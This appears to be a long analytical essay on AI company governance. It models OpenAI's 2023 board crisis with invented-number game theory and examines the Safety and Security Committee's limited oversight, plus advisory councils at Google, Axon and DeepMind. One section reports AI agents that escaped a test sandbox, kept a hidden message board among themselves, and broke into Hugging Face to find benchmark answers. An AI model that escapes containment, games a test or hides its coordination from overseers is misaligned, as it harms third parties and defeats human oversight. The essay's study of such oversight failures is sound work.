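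A charter that gives a board the final decision depends on people expecting others to uphold it. Managers and investors will respect the charter if they expect staff and other directors to side with the board, and each of those people is more likely to do so if they think others will. This support can disappear simply because people suspect that everyone else is about to give up on the charter, even if nobody rejects it themselves.

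They also need to agree on who has broken the rules. Hadfield and Weingast's *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) studies how people can sustain a legal order by coordinating their responses to wrongdoing, which requires a shared public standard of what counts as wrong. OpenAI's employees had no such standard for the dismissal. The charter gave the board the power it used, but the employees' letter accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company" by how they used it (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). Many of the people the board needed to defend its rights thought the board was the wrongdoer.

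### A board facing an exit threat

An exit threat is a credible threat by staff, investors or suppliers to leave and take with them what the company needs. A small model can show when such a threat should make a board back down. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Measure the company by its value to the mission, as the board sees it. With the board's decision in force and all the staff in place, the company is worth 100. Backing down costs *c*, partly because the decision presumably had some point and partly because a board that yields once will find it harder to refuse next time. Let *c* be 30, so that backing down leaves 70. If the decision stands, a share *s* of the staff leaves and takes a proportional share of the value. The board should stand firm as long as

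100(1 − *s*) > 100 − *c*, which means *s* < *c*/100.

With these numbers, it should back down if it expects more than 30% of the staff to leave.

Each employee also has a choice to make. Suppose a job at the company, including equity, is worth 10 to an employee if the board backs down. If the decision stands and everybody stays, the job is worth only 8, because the dispute has put a share sale at risk. Every departure makes the equity worth less, so staying is worth 8(1 − *s*). A rival offers everyone a job worth 6. An employee will take it if

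8(1 − *s*) < 6, which means *s* > 25%.

Without that offer, an employee who quits has to look for work alone, which is worth only 2. Quitting then makes sense only if more than 75% of the staff are leaving.

| Share of staff leaving | Value of staying, to an employee | Best choice with an offer worth 6 | Best choice with a fallback worth 2 | Board's value if it stands firm | Board's value if it backs down |
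|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | Stay | Stay | 100 | 70 |
| 20% | 6.4 | Stay | Stay | 80 | 70 |
| 30% | 5.6 | Leave | Stay | 70 | 70 |
| 50% | 4 | Leave | Stay | 50 | 70 |
| 80% | 1.6 | Leave | Leave | 20 | 70 |

Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes, with or without the offer. But with the offer, fewer people have to leave before the rest would do better to follow. A walkout that passes 25% then keeps growing and soon exceeds the 30% that the board can tolerate. Without the offer, half the staff could leave and the rest would still do better to stay.

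Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threat to leave together, and that its offer to hire them "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Salesforce also offered to match the pay of OpenAI researchers who resigned, according to Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*.

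The 30% limit is probably too high. Researchers depend on one another, so losing a fifth of them may cost a company much more than a fifth of its value. If the remaining value is 100(1 − *s*)² instead, the board should back down at about 16%.

The board's limit also depends on where the staff go. Suppose they would continue the same work for a less careful employer, and the board counts this as a harm of 50 if all of them leave, and proportionally less if only some do. Standing firm is then worth 100(1 − *s*) − 50*s* to the board, and its limit falls from 30% to 20%. Rosie Campbell, a safety employee, had this worry about Microsoft. Such a risk gives even a board that cares only about safety a reason to keep the staff together.

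### Why a conditional letter costs so little to sign

The letter did not commit the employees who signed it to leave if the board refused their demands. It described jobs at Microsoft as available "should we choose to join" (quoted in Gulf News).

Employees who signed the letter took some risk of annoying the board, but each new signature reduced that risk, because no board can punish nearly all of its staff and still run a company. The risk of refusing grew, since the few who had not signed would stand out if Altman returned. If signing would do an employee as much harm when the board wins as refusing would when it loses, the employee should sign if they think the board will probably lose, even if they don't intend to leave. Each signature makes that outcome seem more likely, so a letter can gather support very quickly. On Monday, November 20, Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 signatures,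 and by that evening Jones reported more than 700. The increase could be a cascade of this kind, though it could also mean that people needed a few hours to find and read the letter.

For the same reason, the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many people would have left. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which drew on the same Business Insider reporting, says staff had little enthusiasm for Microsoft's offer. They thought Microsoft was bureaucratic and expected to lose money by moving, and one called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff".

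In the model, though, a reluctant employee's threat can still be credible. Everyone prefers Altman's return, worth 10, to an offer worth 6, but each employee will stay if colleagues stay and leave if enough of them leave. Whether the threat was a bluff therefore depended on what employees expected of one another, and they may not have known themselves whether they were bluffing.

The board did not have to be sure that the threat was real, either. If it expected either everyone or nobody to leave, it should have backed down once it put the chance of a walkout above 30%. If it instead tried to estimate how many signatories meant what they had signed, about 31% would have been enough to justify backing down, even if the rest were bluffing, because about 97% of the staff eventually signed.

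A person close to the negotiations told The Irish Times that on Monday, the day before they settled, the directors were still prepared to test whether employees would quit. They may have thought a walkout unlikely, or they may have considered backing down a very bad outcome.

Gehlbach's point about sharing what everyone saves helps explain why the employees could demand the directors' resignations as well as Altman's return. If everyone would leave, the board gets 70 if it backs down and nothing if it stands firm, so it should accept even additional terms it strongly dislikes. But each employee also loses 4 if the walkout goes ahead, so the board has some bargaining power too. The inquiry into Altman's conduct and D'Angelo's place on the new board are the sort of concessions one would expect if both sides feared a walkout.

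### Investors and suppliers

Investors can withhold money and suppliers can withhold computing power. Let these remove fractions *m* and *k* of whatever value remains after the staff have made their choice. The board should now stand firm only if

100(1 − *s*)(1 − *m*)(1 − *k*) > 100 − *c*.

The terms multiply because researchers, money and computers are of little use without one another. Suppose the loss of new investment would cost the company 10% of its value, and a disruption to its computing 20%. If the staff stayed, even both losses together would not make the board back down. But the board could lose 30% of its staff without backing down if neither threat were carried out, 22% if only the investors carried out theirs, 12.5% if only the supplier did, and less than 3% if both did. Groups that could not defeat a board separately can therefore defeat it together, even if they never coordinate.

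Investors can easily make this threat because they lose little by holding back money they have not yet paid. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that some investors were considering writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero. This would have made it harder for the company to raise money, and seemed designed to force the board out. Private buyers had recently been willing to value OpenAI at more than $100 billion, but that market disappeared on the day of the dismissal.

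Investors also had a reason to want Altman back at OpenAI. Venture capital firms could have backed a new company of his but could not invest in a team inside Microsoft, as Fortune pointed out that Monday. Fortune's reporter also understood that one of the firms had helped draft the employees' petition. If so, investors were helping to organize the staff's threat as well as making their own.

A supplier's threat is usually more expensive to carry out. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Nadella testified that Microsoft made money from OpenAI through payments for cloud computing, a share of profits and a return on its investment. Cutting off a healthy OpenAI would have put all three at risk. But once OpenAI's staff were ready to move to Microsoft, Microsoft had much less to lose. It did not need to threaten the board, because its job offer had the same effect. The offer was also more attractive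 to researchers who were used to working with enormous computers, since few other employers could let them continue similar work.

Aghion and Tirole suggest identifying who has real authority by finding out "who gets courted in the organization". Nadella had a good deal of it by that test, since Altman and others consulted him about OpenAI's new directors.

A supplier's power over a board depends on what the board is trying to achieve. Campbell agreed under cross-examination that OpenAI needed computing power to develop commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice. A board that shared her view would set *k* close to zero. But the mission does depend on the supplier if the board thinks it has to build the most advanced AI itself in order to make it safe.

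### When the threat fails

In the model, a board can safely stand firm under several conditions. The most obvious is that too few employees have a good alternative. An offer open to only a fifth of the staff cannot take the company past the 30% limit, unless that fifth accounts for more than a fifth of the company's value. A generous offer can also fail if employees are confident that their colleagues will stay. If the offer is worth 6, each employee still prefers to stay as long as fewer than a quarter leave, but if it is worth more than 8, leaving is better whatever the others do.

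The threat also fails if most of the company's value would remain after the staff left. If three-quarters of it lies in patents, factories or a brand, the board loses only 25 in a complete walkout, which is less than the 30 it would lose by backing down. Almost all of an AI developer's value can leave with its staff, as long as its researchers know how to build the next model and a rival can give them computers.

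A larger *c* also helps the board. If the board believed that its decision had prevented a disaster and put the cost of backing down at 80, it could rationally accept losing up to 80% of its staff. This is one reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from OpenAI. Its directors were not trying to stop a particular model, and they might have tolerated more damage if they had been.

The extreme case is a board that would accept the company's collapse. For such a board, *c* is more than 100, so it prefers an empty company, worth nothing, to an intact one on the wrong course. A threat to destroy the company should have no effect on a board that really believes, as Toner reportedly suggested, that the company's collapse would be consistent with the mission.

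But this holds only if the collapse ends the work that the board objects to. Let *c* be 120, so that backing down is worth −20. If everyone leaves and their work stops, the board gets 0 and should stand firm. If everyone leaves and continues the work at a less careful company, with the harm of 50 used above, the board gets −50 and should back down. In general, a board facing a complete walkout should stand firm only if *c* is greater than 100 plus the harm that the staff would do elsewhere. Microsoft's offer made collapse more likely, and also less attractive to OpenAI's directors.

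It also helps if the staff know in advance that the board is willing to accept collapse. Employees who expect the board to give in can sign a letter at almost no risk. If they are certain it won't, signing cannot bring back the outcome worth 10, and they must decide whether they prefer the outside offer. A board that is determined but looks weak may therefore provoke a threat it would have avoided by making its position clear earlier. Even a clear position may not be enough once employees expect a walkout.

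### Loyalty, silence or money

One could object that this model explains people's behavior only by the shares they hold. OpenAI's employees may have signed because they admired Altman, or because the board had fired him without a proper explanation. The theories above make different predictions, some of which can be checked against what happened.

| Account | What it predicts | What happened at OpenAI |
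|---|---|---|
| Barnard: people obey what they can accept | Those who know and share the reasons for a decision support it | Murati and Sutskever helped make the case against Altman, but signed the letter |
| Hirschman: exit strengthens voice | The threat works best before people leave, and where they have good alternatives | The board settled before the threatened walkout took place, and after Microsoft's offer |
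| Aghion and Tirole: information and the cost of intervening decide who has real authority | An informed board prevails unless overruling people costs too much | The board overruled management, then reversed itself as the cost rose |
| Weingast: rules hold if people expect others to defend them | Support for a rule can collapse suddenly, and public defections speed this up | More than 700 people had signed by Monday evening, including a director who had voted for the dismissal |

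These observations don't rule out the other accounts. Barnard could reply that Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman but stopped believing that removing him served the company's purpose. Still, the reasons signatories gave under oath fit the coordination account best. Murati, Sutskever and Campbell all said they had feared the company would fall apart. Piedmont Exedra reported that Sutskever called switching sides "a Hail Mary". These three are hardly representative of the signatories, since two had criticized Altman's leadership and the third worked on safety. People are also less likely to tell a jury that they acted to protect their shares than to save their company.

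The board's silence must have mattered to some extent. Murati had pressed the directors for fuller reasons, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In the model, good reasons would make staying more attractive and make each employee less likely to expect a walkout. They might have kept the share of employees ready to leave below 25%. But Microsoft's offer had lowered the tipping point to 25% from 75%. Without the offer, an explanation from the board would only have had to keep that share below 75%.

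Loyalty strengthens the employees' threat to leave, so it does not compete with money as an explanation. If every employee is mildly loyal to Altman, the value of the Microsoft job rises from 6 to 7 because it includes working for him, while the value of staying at OpenAI without him falls from 8 to 7. Leaving is then as good as staying even if nobody else goes, and better if anyone does. Without the Microsoft offer, the same loyalty hardly matters. An employee whose fallback is worth 2 would still stay unless about 71% of the staff were leaving.

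Different employees can also have different motives. Suppose 28% of the staff are so devoted to Altman that they will quit whatever happens, and the rest care only about money. Without an outside offer, only the devoted employees leave, and the board keeps a company worth 72 and stands firm. With an offer worth 6, their departure cuts the value of staying to 5.76, so everyone else leaves too. Most of the staff would then be leaving for money, but they would have stayed if the loyal minority had not quit.

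## Overseers who depend on the company for information and staff

Many overseers never make a decision that staff could revolt against, because nobody tells them there is something to decide. Their members usually have other jobs and learn about the company mainly from its managers. OpenAI's 2023 board had this problem, and the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) seems to share it. The SSC can halt the release of a model, yet when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had known that anything was wrong.

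### Learning late and second-hand

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board can raise *p*, its chance of understanding a proposal, by working harder. But hard work does little for an overseer who has not heard about a problem. It helps to split *p* into the chance *t* that a warning reaches the overseer and the chance *u* that the overseer then grasps what it means:

*p* = *t* × *u*

Suppose an engineer's warning has to go through the person in charge of incidents and then an executive before it reaches the committee. If each of the three passes on 80% of warnings (an invented figure), the committee receives only about half of them, since 0.8³ is about 0.51. If it understands 60% of those it receives, about 31% of all warnings are both received and understood. Appointing an expert who raises the committee's understanding to 90% would increase that share to 46%, but no amount of expertise could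 raise it above 51%. Letting the engineer write to the committee directly would raise it to 48% even without the expert (0.8 × 0.6).

Overseers get incomplete information, and get it late, even when nobody hides anything, as in this example. Busy people leave out what seems minor or already fixed, and they often wait until they are sure of a problem before they worry their superiors with it.

An overseer without its own staff also has trouble checking a reassuring answer, because the people it could ask work for whoever gave the answer. This matters most in an emergency, when the company has lawyers and outside experts working for it and the overseer may have nobody to read a contract or a security log.

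### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and made Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, one of its members. The committee began with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes, so Altman was helping to review processes that he ran.

In September 2024 OpenAI made the SSC an independent committee, and Altman lost his seat on it. The Decoder reported that its chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had kept his board seat through the 2023 crisis; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Senior management would brief the committee on the evaluations of major new models, so its main source of information was still people who worked for Altman.

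Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter's job became more important in October 2025 because his oversight was a key part of the restructuring agreements. Under these agreements, the SSC's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings, and the committee can halt a release or order other steps to reduce a risk.

The agreements also promised the SSC a contractual right to approve the company's actions "relating to safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of that phrase. The committee has great power over research if the phrase covers training runs and internal tests, but if it covers only releases, much of the most dangerous work happens before the committee's approval is required.

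### Who decides on an ordinary release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets out the company's normal procedure. Staff test each new frontier model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders. The group judges whether the model has reached "High" capability, which would make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, or "Critical" capability, which would create new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

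The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or strengthening them. It tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and the SSC oversees the process and can step in.

Everyone in this procedure except the SSC works for the company. That is sensible in many ways, since employees know the models best. But by the time a model reaches the SSC, employees have chosen the tests, interpreted the results and decided that the model is ready.

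Not For Private Gain also criticizes OpenAI for not having updated the framework since the restructuring, so that it left out the SSC's power to stop a deployment. In May 2026 the company published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain argues that the new one is weaker, partly because it largely covers models that outsiders can use. The incident two months later involved a model that was not available to outsiders.

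### The delays that Kolter described

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models", as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom. In the transcript Not For Private Gain quotes, he added that the committee had often asked for information or more data before its final review, and that some of these requests also delayed a model. He said nobody had pushed back.

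The public does not know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. He had an interest in describing his own committee as effective, but he was under oath and talking about events that others at OpenAI would remember. His testimony is good evidence that the SSC does more than give advice.

Management's past acceptance of the committee's delays is weaker evidence about a crisis than about ordinary operations. Management may have accepted them because it respects the committee's authority, or because the committee asked only for delays that did little harm to the business. A two-week wait for better test results is very different from an indefinite halt to a model that investors expect before a share sale.

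The requests for data may matter more than the formal delays. Before a release, managers want the committee to finish its review, so they have a reason to answer its questions quickly, and the committee can wait until they do. But training runs and internal tests continue until somebody stops them, so a committee that doesn't know about a dangerous test cannot delay it, whatever its formal powers.

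### Eight weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The incident of July 2026 began in training runs and internal tests. OpenAI was testing its newest models on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, in a "sandbox" that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents escaped the sandbox, shared information on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of this.

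OpenAI published a detailed chronology in its technical report on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal server | No known response |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
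| July 4–5 | Agents' activity crashed the server, and responders found signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Staff took the server offline, then rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they had found |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed | |
| July 8 | Agents regained access to the internet | No known response until July 19 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not connect its models to the intrusion |
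| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led investigators to the agents | OpenAI stopped the tests, linked them to the break-in and informed Hugging Face |

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. An internal team had seen signs of the agents' message board in May, and responders identified it as a message board on June 27. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered. About eight weeks passed between the internal team's observation and the day OpenAI understood what its models had done.

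OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that responsibility for those decisions was unclear in June and July. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has described which kinds of employee should respond, but not when someone must inform the SSC.

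### What the committee is known to have heard

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21, it said it was "regularly briefing" the SSC on new security controls and their impact. A spokesperson said on July 24 that the SSC was overseeing the company's review, according to Fortune (2026). The company did not mention any earlier briefing. In September, Not For Private Gain still could not say whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

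The SSC probably did not know about the message board before July 19, since the leaders who would presumably have briefed it did not know either. Even an honest briefing from them would have been misleading. But those leaders did know by July 5 that something had taken control of an internal server during a test of hacking ability. If they told the committee, it had up to two days to ask them to delay the restart until they understood the cause. If they did not, the committee missed its best chance to prevent the intrusion.

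One criticism of the SSC applies regardless of these dates. OpenAI had systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of these systems would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The committee's job includes overseeing safety practices during development, so it could have asked months earlier which activities the monitors covered. Perhaps it did, and management decided that covering everything was too expensive. But a part-time committee is less likely to think of such a question than one with a few full-time analysts.

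The imbalance continued after the incident. Teams across OpenAI reported to its executives, while outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike supported the company's investigation. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, wrote a separate report on the models' behavior. The SSC oversaw all this, but there is no public sign that it hired its own investigators or lawyers. Its position was also slightly awkward, because a full review would have to cover what the committee itself had known.

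Senator Josh Hawley called the decision not to take stronger action earlier "reckless" and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about restrictions on the independent investigators, TechSpot reported. If those restrictions were serious, they also affected the SSC, which had few other ways to check the company's account.

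### Two boards with nearly the same members

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the OpenAI Foundation who did not also sit on the company's board. Every other member of the SSC therefore helped to govern the business as a company director while also checking, as a Foundation director, whether it was safe. Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

One advantage of this overlap is that company directors hear about plans and budgets that managers might never show to a separate charity. In principle, the two roles should not conflict over safety and security, because company directors must also consider only the mission on those issues.

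But company directors also get most of their information from management, so overseers who sit on the company's board learn less from it than it seems. As overseers, they may also have to judge a research plan they already approved as directors. Not For Private Gain notes that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Directors on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside counsel.

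The restructuring agreements gave the OpenAI Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who was not on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year under the agreements, calls this the bare minimum, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

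Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises a US government body that tests AI models, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. The recusal does not limit his work for the SSC, but holding two demanding roles leaves him less time for each.

His appointment probably makes the committee better at recognizing danger. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He raises *u*, the committee's chance of understanding a warning, much more than *t*, its chance of receiving one, though he may improve *t* somewhat because former colleagues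 might contact him and he knows what to ask for. He also advised the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that is hard to apply to a committee that works in private.

The SSC's lack of staff could be a bigger handicap than the overlap. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. They are employed by the company, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee it. The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, but the agreement governing this support is secret. Taylor testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing the SSC. Still, a chair who sees safety as the company's job is unlikely to press for a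 large independent staff.

### Losing people who might tell the overseers

A committee without its own staff relies on people inside the company to assemble its evidence. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded it at the end of July 2026, just after the Hugging Face incident. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

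Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for particular risks. Constantin first wrote that no single team now had a full view of the risks. The SSC may have lost nothing if Jain's office combines the work, but if each leader reports separately, the committee could miss a danger that spans several subjects. The Hugging Face incident spanned more than one, since it involved both a security failure and models pursuing their task in ways nobody wanted.

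In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

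Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC and two other bodies. They denied leaking to the press and said they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Korbak said he had followed the policies that existed at the time, while OpenAI was still developing rules for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni said he had worked with board members and senior executives on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

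By contrast, Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and said the IT department had failed to remove that access when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence. A company may have good reasons to punish employees who mishandle secrets, including safety researchers. But the dismissals could weaken oversight even if OpenAI's account is correct. The three wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak and unsure which contacts the company allowed. Employees who are afraid to talk to METR may also hesitate to write to Kolter. OpenAI could reduce this risk by stating clearly that staff may take any safety concern, including confidential details, directly to the SSC.

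Outside assessors could give the SSC another source of information. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot seems much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The pilot's value to the committee depends on whether assessors can report to the committee without going through management, and whether the committee can choose what they examine.

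### Did the SSC fail?

The main argument that the SSC worked out of public view is that, after July, OpenAI made expensive decisions that an effective safety committee would have wanted. In August the company slowed development of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and introduced controls that would increase the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20%.

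In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Nobody has said publicly who made the decision. Under the ordinary procedure, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders would have decided. The SSC may have insisted on the decision, agreed to it or only been told about it.

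None of these decisions needed the SSC. OpenAI's own framework required the company to slow down Astra, and it was under pressure from the Senate, the press and its own researchers. Management had strong reasons to be careful after a public embarrassment.

The case that the SSC failed is stronger for the weeks before July 20. If nobody told the committee about the warnings, management bypassed it, perhaps unintentionally. If the committee knew about some of them, it misjudged the danger or could not get its way, and the tests went on. In either case, the arrangement did not do what the attorneys general had wanted, which was to give people with a duty only to the mission a say in important safety decisions.

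That judgment applies to the arrangement. Outsiders cannot assess the conduct of Kolter and his colleagues, because what was reasonable on July 6 depends on what they had heard by then. The SSC seems to have real influence over releases, which managers must bring to it, but no demonstrated influence over research, where it has to find out for itself what is happening.

OpenAI could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing the date the SSC first heard about each warning and what it asked for in response. Not For Private Gain wants this information in the annual public report that the restructuring agreements require. If the committee heard about the compromised server before July 7 and accepted the restart, it needs better judgment or more independent members. If it first heard on July 20, the lack of any rule requiring someone to notify the committee mattered much more than its membership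 or formal powers.

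## Advisory councils that a company can ignore or dissolve

The SSC can at least halt a release, but most outside councils can only advise the company that set them up. The company also decides what they may examine, how much money they get and how long they exist. Members who lose an argument can resign in public, which may embarrass the company, but they can do it only once. The company is then left with no council, or with the members who objected least.

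### Google's nine-day council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders with no power over any product. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Google executive Walker (2019) presented it as a complement to the company's internal procedures for applying its AI Principles, an ethical charter from the year before. Time reported that Google wanted advice on questions such as facial recognition and algorithmic bias.

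One of the eight members of Google's AI ethics council was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter asking the company to remove her because of views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Mobile World Live noted that another member, the academic Alessandro Acquisti, left within a week, saying the council was not the "right forum" for him to work on these issues. On April 4 Google added a note to its original announcement saying it was ending the council, which "can't function as we wanted".

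Google dissolved the council before it had given any advice, so nobody learned how the company would have treated advice it disliked. The case is better evidence of how easily a company can abolish such a body, because Google needed nobody's consent and faced no obvious consequences beyond some bad press that it was already getting.

The employees had asked Google to remove only James, but Google dissolved the whole council. Removing her would have angered conservatives and keeping her would have angered the staff, so dissolving the council was probably the easiest option for management. A council with a few years of useful work might have had defenders inside the company. This one had no record, and its critics were the people most likely to want outside oversight of Google.

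### The Axon resignations

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of about a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board could only advise, but Axon had promised to consult it. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members recalled that for a time they saw their influence "play out in some of Axon's decisions". For example, Axon kept facial recognition off its body cameras.

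The board spent more than a year studying a proposal to put Tasers on drones. Axon wanted to start with a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. In the spring of 2022, the board voted 8–4 against even the pilot, according to AI News.

A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, then announced a much bigger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other likely targets, and to surround those places with cameras that streamed live video. Fortune (2022) noted that Smith had been promoting the idea since at least 2019, but The Markup (2023) reported that the board had never considered the drone as a response to mass shootings. Axon had asked for advice on a small version of the project and been told no, and it announced the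 large version without asking.

Members of Axon's ethics board had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before it announced its plan for a Taser-equipped drone, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Nine of them resigned on June 6, saying that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them (Policing Project, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*, 2022). Only eight members had voted against a limited pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not voted against it.

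Axon said it was halting its plans for a Taser drone on the same day that most of the board walked out (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). Formal advice and private pleading had both failed to change Smith's course. The idea was also attracting plenty of criticism from outside, but the timing suggests that the walkout mattered a good deal.

Axon did stop the project, at least for a while. Its statement called this a pause, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), so Smith remained free to return to the idea. By September 2023 Axon had bought a maker of military drones, The Markup reported. The purchase shows that Axon was still interested in drones, but not that it had revived the Taser drone. By then, the nine people who had studied the subject most closely for Axon could comment only as outsiders.

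### When a threat to resign is worth something

A company that wants to ignore its council can compare what it would gain, *G*, with the damage that a mass resignation would do, *R*. If it puts the chance of a resignation at *q*, ignoring the advice pays when

*G* > *qR*.

If *R* is 30 (again an invented number), the threat works for a project worth 10 as long as the company thinks a resignation is more than one-third likely. It never works for a project worth 40, even if the company is certain that everyone will leave. No sensible member would give up all future influence over a small disagreement, so in those cases *q* is close to zero and the council can rely only on persuasion.

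The threat is therefore most effective against a project that members find alarming and the company can do without. Axon's drone fits that description fairly well, because it was still a concept and no customer was paying for it. The threat would be much less effective against a product on which the next year's revenue depends, which is the situation that matters most for an oversight body in a crisis.

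The number of members who resign also matters. When a single critic leaves, the remaining members are more agreeable on average, which may suit the company. The nine Axon members who left together did far more damage. OpenAI's employees also acted as a group in 2023, but their tactic was better. They publicly threatened to quit, got what they wanted and kept their jobs. The Axon members pleaded in private and then resigned in public, so they had already used up their leverage by the time Axon backed down.

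### DeepMind's contract with its owner

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders wanted something much stronger than an advisory council. The two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the sale, according to 9to5Google, which drew on an article in the magazine *1843*. The agreement was meant to stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology unilaterally, and it gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

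If that account is right, the ethics board had more formal authority than any other body in this section. But that authority was over something that did not exist yet, so the board could go years without making a decision that anyone at Google had to obey. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had met, according to an article republished by the Oxford Martin School. The board was rumored to include DeepMind's three founders, who by then worked for Google.

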